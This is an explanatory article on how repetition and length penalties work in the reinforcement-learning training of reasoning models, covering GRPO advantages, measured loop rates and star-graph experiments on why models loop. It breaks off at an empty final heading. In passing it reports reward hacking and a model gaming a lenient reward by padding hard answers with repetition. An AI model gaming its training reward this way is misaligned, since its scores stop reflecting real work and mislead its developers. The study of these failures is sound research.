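# Repetition and overthinking penalties in the reinforcement-learning training of reasoning models

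## How reasoning models are trained, and what counts as repetition or overthinking

Reasoning models are large language models that write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. On a hard mathematics problem, the chain of thought can run to tens of thousands of tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model produces one at a time. A model may repeat one sentence until it reaches the length limit, return to the same failed idea in different words, or keep rechecking an answer that was right the first time. Every token takes computing time, and a response that reaches the limit without an answer is useless. Many developers therefore train models with penalties that lower a model's score when its reasoning repeats itself or runs long.

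### Rewarding the right answer

Language models first learn by imitation, predicting the next token in existing text. Imitation can produce long reasoning if the examples contain it. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Yeo, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses "long chain of thought" to mean lengthy reasoning in which the model also tries several approaches, backs out of those that fail, and finds and corrects its own mistakes.

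In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. In mathematics and programming, the program can score an attempt without a human judge by comparing the final answer with a known solution or running the code against tests. This kind of score is called a verifiable reward.

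*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the best-known training recipe. A mathematics rollout receives a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. A second, equally weighted reward checks the format, which requires the reasoning to appear between two prescribed tags. Neither reward grades the reasoning itself. The researchers chose not to use neural networks as graders because they had seen that large-scale training with them tends to lead to reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what the score was meant to measure. *Nature* published the work in September 2025, and a researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* called the model "quite influential" in the field.

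DeepSeek's training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), turns these rewards into updates. For each question the model writes a group of rollouts, 16 in DeepSeek's runs, and rollout *i* receives an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

Here r is the reward, n the number of rollouts in the group and std the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes a rollout more probable and a negative one makes it less probable, and the size of the advantage sets the strength of the update. Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts get the answer right, and ignore the format reward. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

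GRPO keeps the model from changing too fast in two ways. It clips how far a single update can move the probability of a rollout, and it includes a separate term in the objective that penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard method, instead includes the drift penalty in the reward, at every token. DeepSeek's researchers note that this may act as an unintended length penalty, since a longer response has more penalized tokens, and that it may keep responses from growing.

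Below the maximum length, a correctness reward puts no direct pressure on the model to be brief. The advantage applies to the whole rollout, so a correct answer after 800 tokens and a correct answer after 30,000 tokens both get +1.73, even if the longer one contains a long detour, and the tokens in the detour get +1.73 too. An overlong response, one that hits the maximum length before it gives an answer, scores 0 and gets a negative advantage in any group where other rollouts succeed. Yeo and colleagues point out that the length limit therefore works as an implicit penalty even when the reward has no explicit length penalty.

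### What happened to DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the cleanest test of this method, because DeepSeek trained it from a base model without first showing it examples of reasoning. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each. Single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Average response length also grew steadily, though the reward had no term for length. The added text contained more checking and more alternative approaches, and at one stage the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent.

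At training step 8,200, the researchers doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both accuracy and response length jumped. This suggests that the old limit had been restricting useful reasoning, and that a tighter one could do the same.

According to the paper's introduction, the text was also hard to read and mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought. DeepSeek's model card, the public description released with the weights, lists "endless repetition" before both problems but gives no figure for how often it occurred.

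The researchers began training the successor, DeepSeek-R1, with several thousand readable examples of reasoning. They built these from R1-Zero's output, keeping only correct answers and filtering with rules that included repetition detection. They also added a reward for the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language, which made the text easier to read but slightly lowered performance. The reward for R1 had no separate term against repetition or length. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the finished model still reasoned too much about simple questions. The model card recommends a temperature (the setting for randomness in the choice of tokens) between 0.5 and 0.7 to prevent endless repetitions or incoherent text.

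In smaller models, reasoning can grow longer than is useful. Yeo and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to imitate long chains of thought, and then trained them with a plain reward of 1 for a correct answer. Both models' reasoning grew until it reached the limit of about 16,000 tokens. Accuracy then fell because more and more rollouts ended before giving an answer.

### Loops, overthinking and hard problems

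A response can be long for four different reasons, and a token count does not distinguish between them. The first three invented examples below are attempts at an easy problem, finding the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 5.

A verbatim loop is the same string of text many times over, often until the token limit:

> The remainder depends on the power. The remainder depends on the power.
>
> The remainder depends on the power. The remainder depends on the power.

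In a semantic loop the wording changes while the idea, check or failed attempt stays the same:

> Maybe the remainders form a pattern. But I can't be sure the pattern lasts up to 100.
>
> What if I list them and look for a cycle? Still, nothing guarantees the cycle goes that far.

Overthinking is reasoning that continues after it has stopped improving the answer:

> 7 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, and 2⁴ leaves 1. Since 100 is a multiple of 4, the answer is 1. To check, 7¹⁰⁰ ends in the digit 1, so it leaves 1 again. As another check, 49 leaves −1, and (−1)⁵⁰ is 1.

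And some reasoning is long because the problem needs it:

> Case 11 has no solutions, since the left side is even and the right side is odd. Case 12 gives n = 40, which breaks the bound I assumed in case 3, so I have to redo case 3.

The last example goes back over old ground, as the semantic loop does, but with new information in hand.

Repetition in real traces is not always exact. *AgentVQA* (2026), a benchmark of visual understanding, includes a verbatim loop from a model describing a video, which repeated "The person then places another triangle next to the circle and the triangle" again and again. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, describe a more borderline case. They asked a small model from Google's Gemma 4 family to list the 88 constellations, and every entry from number 48 on was Volans. The numbering kept advancing,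 so no two lines were quite identical.

One form of repetition can also turn into another. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave a small reasoning model an AIME problem about pairing letters into two-letter words. The model started sensibly, then entered a semantic loop in which it kept deriving the same fact about the words, and finally repeated one statement endlessly. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, observed the same order in loops made of sentences, where the model's internal states began to cycle while the sentences still differed in wording. A detector that compares strings would detect only the later stage, when the wording itself repeats.

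Researchers set different thresholds even for verbatim loops. Pipis and colleagues count a response as looping if the same run of 30 consecutive words or tokens appears in it at least 20 times. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* requires only four repeats over at least 60 characters. Lazaridis and colleagues require three exact repeats of a stretch of 5 to 40 tokens at the end of the text. A response that ends with the same 40-token sentence ten times is a loop by the last two criteria but not by the first, so loop rates from different sources can rarely be compared directly.

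The other borders depend on judgement. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts responses into direct answering, effective reflection, excessive reflection and persistent looping. Effective reflection corresponds to useful long reasoning, and persistent looping to the verbatim loop. Excessive reflection covers any reconsidering after progress has stopped, so it includes both semantic loops and overthinking. It helps to keep those two apart when studying penalties. Stopping a model that already has the right answer does little harm, but a model in a semantic loop may not have an answer, and stopping it early saves tokens without solving the problem.

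Overthinking is also easier to identify after a response is finished than while the model is generating it. In the remainder example, the second check was wasted because the first answer was right. If the first answer had been wrong, the same check would have been the error correction that Yeo and colleagues count among the marks of good long reasoning. A training program can use the reference answer to find where a rollout first reached it, but the model has no reference answer when it is in use.

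Researchers use "doom loop" for two kinds of repetition, so two reports of a falling doom-loop rate may concern different failures. In *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centric models, and in Liquid AI's work, it means a verbatim loop, in which a span of text repeats until the output budget runs out. Lazaridis and colleagues use "doom looping" for a semantic loop, in which a model spends thousands of tokens revisiting and rephrasing one uncertain fact without settling it. They use "tight loop" and "soft loop" for the kind of repetition that the Liquid AI researchers set out to remove.

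### Penalties in training and penalties at generation time

"Repetition penalty" is also ambiguous. In most software for running language models, it is a setting that changes token probabilities while the model writes. This is a decoding penalty, which does not change the model's weights. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) lists the standard kinds. A multiplicative penalty scales down the score of any token that has already occurred. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from that score, and a frequency penalty subtracts more each time the token recurs. No-repeat n-gram blocking forbids any token that would complete a sequence already in the text. The paper's own method, DRY, penalizes only tokens that would extend a copy of earlier text, and the penalty grows as the copy gets longer.

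Most of these rules take no account of whether a repeat is legitimate. Code has to reuse the same commands, and ordinary prose reuses stock phrases. When Lazaridis and colleagues set the multiplicative penalty to 1.30 on one Gemma 4 model, 22 of 30 attempts at a programming task ran to the maximum length with steadily worsening syntax. The penalty had made the Rust command `writeln!` so improbable that the model replaced it with an invented one, `writable!`. A stock refusal came out as "I cannot help with thus". At 1.15 the code was unharmed, and the largest model in the family showed no such damage in the code tests even at 1.30, so the harm depends on the strength of the penalty and the model. Liquid AI's engineers call the decoding penalty a "band-aid".

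In training, a repetition penalty is a deduction from a rollout's reward. It doesn't alter how the rollout's tokens are chosen. The lower reward changes the advantages used to update the weights. Afterwards the model runs without the penalty and, if training worked, repeats itself less. If one of the four correct rollouts in the group of 16 above loses 0.2 of its reward for repetition, its advantage drops from 1.73 to 1.36, while that of the other three rises to 1.84. Training still makes the repetitive rollout more probable, but less so than the other three. A length penalty works the same way, with the deduction based on length.

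Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* describes how the company used a reward penalty on repeated n-grams early in the reinforcement learning of a small reasoning model that it released. Such training takes more work than changing a decoding setting because, as Liquid AI notes, it needs carefully calibrated rewards and a lot of compute to generate fresh rollouts.

Whether shortening a model's reasoning is worthwhile depends first on accuracy. A 40% cut is useful if the model still solves as many problems as before, but not if the missing text helped it solve them, as some of R1-Zero's reasoning evidently did.

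A model might also game the penalty by satisfying it without reasoning any better. Yeo and colleagues saw a model lengthen its work on hard questions by repeating itself when the reward was lenient towards long wrong answers. Similarly, a detector that matches exact strings would not penalize paraphrased repetition.

It is unclear whether a penalty fixes looping or only hides it. Lazaridis and colleagues encountered a similar problem when they edited model weights to suppress repetition. Across four models, detected loops on unseen prompts and seeds fell from 46 to 12 in 384 responses. With a larger token budget, however, the remaining failures in the two bigger models shifted towards endless self-correction over facts they could not recall.

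## Why reasoning models loop: measurements of released models and small-scale experiments

Whether a penalty can stop looping depends on what causes it. Pipis and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence. They measured loops in nine released reasoning models, then reproduced the looping in models small enough to study closely.

### Loop rates in released models

They gave each model the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests. They sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of 30,000 tokens and no decoding penalty. At temperature 0 (greedy decoding), the model always writes its most probable next token. They used the strict loop criterion described earlier, counting a response as looping if it contained the same run of 30 words or tokens at least 20 times.

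| Model | Training | Loop rate at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | imitates DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | imitates DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | imitates DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | imitates DeepSeek-R1 | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | imitates QwQ-32B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | imitates QwQ-32B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | teacher of the OpenThinker3 models | 4% |
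| Phi-4-reasoning | imitates OpenAI's o3-mini | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | the same, plus light reinforcement learning | 45% |

All nine looped at temperature 0, and the rates fell as the temperature rose. Within a family, smaller models looped more.

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate text that a teacher model wrote. OpenThinker3-1.5B learned from QwQ-32B, yet it looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for its teacher. A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour exactly would loop just as rarely, so most of the student's loops probably come from something it failed to learn. Pipis and colleagues call these failures "errors in learning".

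Problem difficulty also affects looping. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its attempts at the five hardest problems from each 15-problem exam and 13% of its attempts at the five easiest, with difficulty judged by accuracy at temperature 0.8. The two Phi-4 models were the exception and looped more on easy problems. They often found and presented the answer, then repeated lines such as "We'll produce answer in plain text" without end.

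The last two rows of the table compare Phi-4-reasoning with Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which had an extra round of reinforcement learning. Their loop rates are about the same, so there is no sign that the extra training removed loops. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one pair of models and a light round of training.

These rates also depend on the detector being strict. When Pipis and colleagues loosened the criterion to a run of 10 words or tokens appearing 10 times, QwQ-32B's rate rose from 4% to 49%. They read the newly flagged responses from the models they tested this way and found that nearly all were false alarms, such as solutions that had good reason to reuse an algebraic expression. Anyone who builds a repetition detector into a reward has to choose a threshold too.

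### A hard step beside an easy one

On the letter-pairing problem described earlier, the student could always restate how a two-letter word is formed, but it had not learned to reliably take the next step toward a solution. Pipis and colleagues cut the response of the student, OpenThinker3-1.5B, just before its final loop and had both student and teacher continue from there, 50 times each at temperature 0.7. They then used GPT-5 to check whether each continuation contained at least one of the insights needed to solve the problem. GPT-5 found such an insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and 1 of the student's.

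To study this in isolation, they built a route-finding task on a star graph, adapting a design by Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan. A start node leads to a central node, the root. Five chains of nodes branch out from the root, each ending in its own leaf, and one leaf is the goal. The model receives the start, the goal and the links between the randomly labeled nodes, and must write out a walk from the start to the goal.

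The root is the only node with a choice, because every other node has one way forward. To choose correctly there, a model has to work out which branch ends at the goal before taking the first step. Small language models trained to predict the next node easily learn the later steps but barely learn the first.

The training walks imitate reasoning that sometimes backtracks. At every node, the walk moves one step towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. A model that learned these probabilities perfectly would never loop under greedy decoding, because moving forward is always more likely.

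Now suppose that the model cannot tell the five branches apart. Whatever it does at the root, it must use the same probabilities in every puzzle. Let *p* be the probability of a reset in the training walks, *n* the number of branches, *q*₀ the model's probability for a reset, and *q*₁ to *q*ₙ its probabilities for the branches. If each branch is correct equally often, the average training loss at the root is:

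loss = −p log q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) × (log q₁ + … + log qₙ)

The loss is lowest when *q*₀ = *p* and every branch gets (1 − *p*)/*n*. The reset keeps its full share because it is equally common in every puzzle and easy to recognise. The forward step loses most of its share because the model has to spread that share across five candidates.

With the numbers above, each branch gets 0.7/5 = 0.14 and the reset keeps 0.30, so greedy decoding takes the reset. The walk returns to the start and moves to the root, where the probabilities are the same, so it resets again and loops forever. Three branches would be enough to cause this, since each would get about 0.23, but with two each would get 0.35, which is more than the reset's 0.30.

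Pipis and colleagues call this pattern risk aversion. It requires a step that is hard to learn and an easy action that leads back to where the model has already been. Chains of thought contain many such easy actions, including restating, rechecking and starting over. That may be why ordinary instruction-tuned models, which learn from fewer such passages, often loop less. Liquid AI gives a related account of loops in its own models, listing the combination of overtrained tokens and uncertainty as one of three mechanisms. An early version of its LFM2.5-2.6B model looped in 10.2% of its responses to hard mathematics and coding prompts.

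The calculation assumes a model whose choice depends only on the current node. A transformer's choice can depend on the whole walk so far, so it could behave differently on its tenth visit to a node. Pipis and colleagues therefore trained a transformer with about 85 million parameters on two million walks. The results here are from a corrected version, which they retrained after a reader found an error in how the code handled padding. Under greedy decoding, the model still bounced between the start and the root, and it reached the goal in only 5.48% of puzzles, compared with the 20% expected from picking a branch at random.

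Shorter branches made the root choice easier, and the same network then learned to favour the correct branch and hardly looped at any temperature. Shrinking the network brought the loops back. On the short-branch puzzles under greedy decoding, a 12-layer version never went back from the root to the start, a 2-layer version did so about 10 times per walk, and a 1-layer version about 53 times. The same thing may be happening in the released models, where a step that a large model has learned can remain too hard for a small one.

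### What temperature changes, and what a penalty might

Raising the temperature to 1 makes the model choose in proportion to its probabilities. In the example, it then leaves the root on 70% of visits, so the loop soon breaks. But the correct branch still has a probability of only 0.14, and accuracy stayed near 20% even where the loops had shrunk. These training walks never included a wrong branch, so the model had not learned to try a different branch after a reset.

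Pipis and colleagues then trained a version on walks that did explore. At the root, these walks took the correct branch with probability 0.5, one of the four wrong branches with a combined probability of 0.2, and the reset with probability 0.3. A walk that reached a wrong leaf went back to the start and continued from there. At temperature 1, this model reached the goal in about 72% of puzzles, but its walks averaged 67.4 tokens, about 2.74 times the perfect learner's average of 24.6.

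The extra length comes from the same hedging. A model that can't tell the five branches apart spreads a probability of 0.7 over them, so it picks the correct one on about 14% of its visits to the root, compared with 50% for a perfect learner. It eventually picks the correct branch, but needs many more visits to do so. The released OpenThinker3 students show a similar pattern at high temperatures, where they mostly stop looping but still write considerably longer responses than their teacher.

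Pipis and colleagues did not test a repetition penalty in this example, but the arithmetic suggests what one would do. Suppose the penalty cut the probability of a reset at the root from 0.30 to 0.05, and the freed probability spread evenly over the five branches. Each branch would then have a probability of 0.95/5 = 0.19, so greedy decoding would take a branch and follow it to the end. The loop would be gone, and a repetition detector would register a complete success, but the choice would still be right only one time in five, because a penalty on resets contains no information about which branch leads to the goal.

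Reaching the goal one time in five is still better than 5.48%, so the penalty would have some value. It might also help indirectly, because about three rollouts in a group of 16 would now reach the goal, and a correctness reward could reinforce those. It is unclear whether the model could then learn the choice, since it had not learned it from two million worked examples.

In the walks that explore, going back to the start is the only way to recover from a wrong branch. A penalty on every return would therefore discourage these useful resets along with the idle ones at the root.

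### Errors that come back at the same decision point

In some loops, the model keeps advancing through its reasoning before returning to the same point. On an AIME problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, OpenThinker3-1.5B made the same error several times, each time following it to the same contradiction and starting again.

Pipis and colleagues reproduced this with a version of the star graph that has no hard choice. Each training walk picks one of the five branches at random and follows it to its leaf. If the leaf is wrong, the walk returns to the root and picks again. At the root, the model only has to learn to give each branch a probability of 0.2.

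The model learns this almost correctly. It might give one branch a probability of 0.23 and another 0.18, a difference that would hardly matter in a single decision. But the errors persist, so a branch that is slightly ahead on one visit tends to be ahead on the next. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable branch, so the walk goes down the same failed branch again. On average, the model visited its most-used branch 11.84 times per walk, and it found the goal in only 44% of puzzles.

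The model's tendency to repeat its choice at the root must come partly from its learned probabilities, so copying its own earlier choice cannot fully explain it. Pipis and colleagues compared the model's predictions on consecutive visits to the root. The top choice was the same in 80% of cases, and the second choice was the same in 60%. Greedy decoding never outputs the second choice, so the model had no record of it to copy.

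Raising the temperature worked far better here than in the hard case. Accuracy was about 99% at every tested temperature above 0, and at temperature 1 the walks were about as long as a perfect learner's (29.6 tokens against 29.9). The errors were small enough for a little randomness to cancel them. Training on walks that slightly favoured untried branches also worked, and greedy decoding then never revisited a branch and always found the goal.

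The two mechanisms can also combine, and then a model may return to a branch because it has already failed there. In a version with ten branches, the training walks took the correct one with probability 0.5 and four of the nine wrong ones with probability 0.125 each. The model cannot tell the branches apart at first. After one failed trip, it can recognise only the wrong branch it has just visited, and its best estimate for that branch is the training frequency of 0.125. The other nine share the remaining 0.875, or about 0.097 each, so the branch that failed is now the most probable single choice. In the experiment, greedy decoding found the goal in 15% of these puzzles.

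### Why a loop is hard to leave

Repetition also makes further repetition more likely, whatever started it. Xu, Liu and colleagues measured this effect in *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), before reasoning models existed. They fed sentences repeated 100 times each to a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles, and tracked the probability it assigned to each token in each copy. They tested 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens.

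A single earlier copy of a sentence made more than 90% of the tokens more probable. The probabilities kept rising with further copies until they levelled off. They rose faster and ended higher for sentences that were already likely, which makes greedy decoding more vulnerable to repetition because it tends to write such sentences.

Very little training data may be enough to produce this effect. In their hard version of the star graph, Pipis and colleagues replaced one training walk in a thousand with a walk that only cycled between the start and the root. The resulting model behaved much as before early in a walk, but once it had started to loop, its probability of another reset climbed towards 1. At temperature 0.2, in the version without exploration, the average number of returns from the root rose from about 6 to about 34 per walk, and accuracy fell from 20% to 10%. Web text probably contains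 some endlessly repeated passages too, so ordinary pretraining could have the same effect.

*What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes a long-running disagreement between researchers who attribute repetition to the training text and those who attribute it to copying circuits in the trained network. The main suspected circuits are induction heads, attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and make whatever followed it more likely to come next. The two explanations are compatible, since repeated training data affects how these heads form. A survey, *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), describes another mechanism that appears early in training and needs no copying circuit, in which attention collapses onto tokens that carry little information, such as line breaks, and the model repeats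 itself.

Duan and colleagues studied how loops begin and continue in full-sized reasoning models. They built LoopBench, a set of 700 tasks chosen to provoke loops, with 100 in each of seven types. Three types are long calculations, often to hundreds of digits: square roots, long division and Newton's method. The other four are the Tower of Hanoi, puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, logic puzzles about who knows what, and path planning. They distinguish numerical loops, in which digits repeat, from statement loops, in which sentences repeat.

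To find where a statement loop starts, Duan and colleagues averaged the model's internal activations over each sentence and grouped the sentences into 200 clusters by similarity. The sequence of clusters became periodic while the model was still in the semantic stage described earlier. In this stage, words such as "But" and "Wait" were unusually frequent and received an unusually large share of the model's attention. Duan and colleagues interpret this as the model getting stuck and repeatedly retrying. They think these words trigger the loop, though the comparison can't rule out that the words are only a symptom of being stuck.

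When a model starts repeating itself verbatim, its entropy, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next token, abruptly drops almost to zero, and the most likely token has nearly all the probability. As the loop continues, the model's internal activations for a given word become almost identical from one repetition to the next.

Attention patterns help explain why a loop continues. Duan and colleagues found that attention in the models they examined was concentrated on the first few tokens and the most recent ones, a pattern they call V-shaped. This is harmless in normal writing. In a loop, however, the recent text consists of repeats, so the model attends mostly to the passage it is repeating, and each new copy strengthens this tendency.

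Zhang and colleagues tested the role of attention more directly by changing it while the model was writing. When a classifier judged that a response was reflecting excessively or looping, they shifted attention back towards the pattern seen in normal responses. Loop rates fell by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models. Distorted attention therefore seems to help keep loops going, though the loops that remained suggest it isn't the only cause.

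Loops can also sometimes be detected in the early phase. Duan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations and raised an alarm when its scores stayed high over several sentences. Depending on the model, the alarm caught 64% to 76% of statement loops before the verbatim stage, on average 1,300 to 1,900 tokens ahead. It also flagged 24% to 34% of responses that never looped, so stopping a response at every alarm would cut off a good deal of sound reasoning.

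### Do larger models loop less?

Pipis and colleagues found that they do, and saw the same trend on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Duan and colleagues report no significant correlation between size and looping, and conclude that the problem lies in how models generate text rather than in limited capacity. Their own results at temperature 0.1 look less clear-cut when split by model family and type of loop:

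| Model | Numerical loops on LoopBench | Statement loops on LoopBench |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30.6% | 61.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 30.4% | 45.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.3% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.6% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33.4% | 7.6% |

Looping differed most between model families. Qwen3-8B looped far less than an R1-distilled model four times its size, so pooling all the models would hide most of any effect of size. Within each family, the smallest model had the most statement loops, and at temperature 0.6 they became rarer with every increase in size in both families. Statement loops resemble the loops in the AIME traces, so the two studies' findings largely agree for this kind of loop.

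The disagreement comes mostly from numerical loops, which became more common with size in the Qwen3 family. Some of these loops may not be failures. One sample task asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places, which is exactly 9,999 followed by 700 decimal zeros. LoopBench counts repeating digits as a loop once they exceed 500 tokens, so a model that writes one digit per token would be marked as looping for answering correctly. If other tasks are similar, a larger model could score worse because it carries out the calculation as instructed.

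Numerical loops were also more widespread than statement loops. They were common in all the groups of open models tested, including base and instruction-tuned models. At temperature 0.6, statement loops affected between 4% and 45% of responses from the open reasoning models and under 3% from the others. Raising the temperature also reduced numerical loops less than statement loops. From 0.1 to 1.0, the statement loops of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell from 61% to 4%, while its numerical loops only halved, from 31% to 15%.

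The two studies found very different looping rates, even on similar problems. In Duan and colleagues' LoopBench experiments, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped in about 17% of its responses to the 2025 AIME at temperature 0.1, compared with 49% at temperature 0 in the table at the start of this section. Duan and colleagues also applied a mild decoding penalty to all open models, used a different detector, and included only 30 AIME problems.

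Lazaridis and colleagues measured looping during recall by asking each of four Gemma 4 models for long factual lists, 64 times with reasoning on and 64 times with it off. With reasoning on, the three smaller models looped 6 times each and the largest, with 31 billion parameters, looped 13 times. With reasoning off, the largest model looped once. When asked for every episode of *The Wire*, the largest model looped in 5 of 8 attempts with reasoning and in none without. The experiment used only eight prompts, so the exact ranking means little, but the results don't support the idea that size alone protects a model from looping.

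The star-graph experiments suggest a way to reconcile these results. Extra capacity reduced loops there by making the hard step learnable. A larger model is more likely to have learned the next step in a competition problem, but it may be no better than a small one at listing episode titles it never memorised, and reasoning gives it more room to repeat itself. Pipis and colleagues suspect that, whatever a model's size, some problems may always be hard enough to make it loop.

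## The arithmetic of length penalties

A length penalty counts tokens, so it can discourage necessary reasoning along with loops and unnecessary checks. Under GRPO, the strength of this effect depends on the other rollouts in the group, so the same penalty can be negligible on a hard problem but determine the whole update on an easy one.

### Three formulas

The simplest design deducts from the reward in proportion to length, and only when the answer is right:

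reward = 1 − γL for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one

Here L is the length of the response and γ is the deduction per unit of length. At γ = 0.01 per thousand tokens, a 4,000-token correct answer earns 0.96 and an 8,000-token one earns 0.92. A correct answer scores above a wrong one as long as γL is below 1, and a wrong answer gains nothing by being short. *Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula as the standard case in its analysis of why length penalties hurt accuracy.

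Kimi k1.5, a 2025 reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used a reward that compares each rollout's length with the rest of its group. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, set it beside five other published penalties:

s = 0.5 − (L − Lmin) / (Lmax − Lmin)

Lmin and Lmax are the lengths of the shortest and longest rollouts in the group. A correct answer receives s, and a wrong answer receives s or 0, whichever is lower. The training program multiplies this value by a weight and adds it to the correctness reward. Before weighting, the shortest rollout gains 0.5 if it is correct, and the longest loses 0.5 whether or not it is correct. A wrong answer gains nothing for being short, but it loses reward if its length is past the midpoint between Lmin and Lmax. Because s is scaled to the group's range of lengths, it always differs by 1 between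 the shortest and longest rollouts, whether they are 6,000 tokens apart or 60.

*DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, leaves length alone until a response comes close to the limit. Its correctness reward is +1 or −1, and the length term, which applies to right and wrong answers alike, is:

- 0 for up to 16,384 tokens
- (16,384 − L) / 4,096 from there to 20,480 tokens, the maximum length
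- −1 beyond the maximum

A correct answer of 18,432 tokens scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and a wrong one of that length scores −1.5. A correct answer that finishes just under the maximum still scores about 0, which is better than any wrong answer. The DAPO researchers introduced this gradual penalty because a flat penalty for every cut-off response had added noise to training. Sound reasoning could score badly only because it exceeded the length limit.

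The soft penalty was one of several techniques added one after another to the training of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Accuracy on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts, rose from 38% to 41% when it was added. An earlier step, leaving overlong rollouts out of the update, had raised accuracy from 30% to 36%, and the complete system reached 50%. The exam has 30 problems, so three percentage points is about one problem. The techniques were added in only one order, so the gain from the soft penalty on its own could be larger or smaller.

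### What GRPO does to the size of a penalty

Take a group of four rollouts that are all correct, with lengths of 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. A plain correctness reward would give all four an advantage of zero. With the linear penalty, and γ measured per thousand tokens, the rewards are 1 − 2γ, 1 − 4γ, 1 − 6γ and 1 − 8γ. Their mean is 1 − 5γ, so they differ from the mean by 3γ, γ, −γ and −3γ. Their standard deviation is √5 × γ, or about 2.24γ. To get the advantages, GRPO divides the differences by the standard deviation, and γ cancels:

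3γ / 2.24γ = 1.34

The four advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 for any positive γ, so a developer who cuts γ from 0.01 to 0.0001 to soften the penalty leaves them unchanged. The table compares this group with other groups of four, with lengths in thousands of tokens.

| Group | Reward | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| All correct: 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1 − γL | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Two correct: 4, 8; two wrong | 1 − γL if correct, γ = 0.01 | +1.04, +0.96, −1.00, −1.00 |
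| One correct, of any length; three wrong | 1 − γL if correct | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| All wrong: 2, 4, 6, 8 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| All wrong: 2, 4, 6, 8 | −γL | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |

When two rollouts are correct and two are wrong, most of the standard deviation comes from the gap between correct and wrong answers, so 4,000 extra tokens lower a correct answer's advantage by only 0.08. If only one rollout is correct, its length has no effect on its advantage, as long as its reward stays above zero. Length matters most when every rollout is correct, which happens mainly on easy problems.

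Li and colleagues give the general form for any length term S that a developer adds to a correctness reward R with weight λ:

advantage = [(R − mean R) + λ(S − mean S)] / std(R + λS)

If R is the same for the whole group, its term vanishes, and λ cancels from what remains. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, with a plain right-or-wrong reward, the size of GRPO's update for a problem equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update is therefore largest when half the answers are right and zero when all are right or all are wrong. Adding a tiny length penalty raises the advantages in a unanimous group from zero to as large, on average, as those in an evenly split one.

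*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two rollouts, dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference in reward. Two correct answers of 4,000 and 4,001 tokens would get advantages of +1 and −1.

Some of Li and colleagues' measurements fit this arithmetic. They trained models with another published penalty, which applies only to correct answers and depends on how far a response's length is from the group's average. Responses on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, averaged 5,788 tokens without a penalty, 1,349 with the penalty's strength set to 0.01, and 1,265 with it set to 0.2. Raising the strength twentyfold thus shortened responses by only 6%. It had a larger effect on MATH-500 accuracy, which was 87.2% without a penalty, 76.0% at 0.01, and 60.5% at 0.2. On the much harder AIME 2024, accuracy stayed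 at about 41% in all three cases.

### Penalising wrong answers

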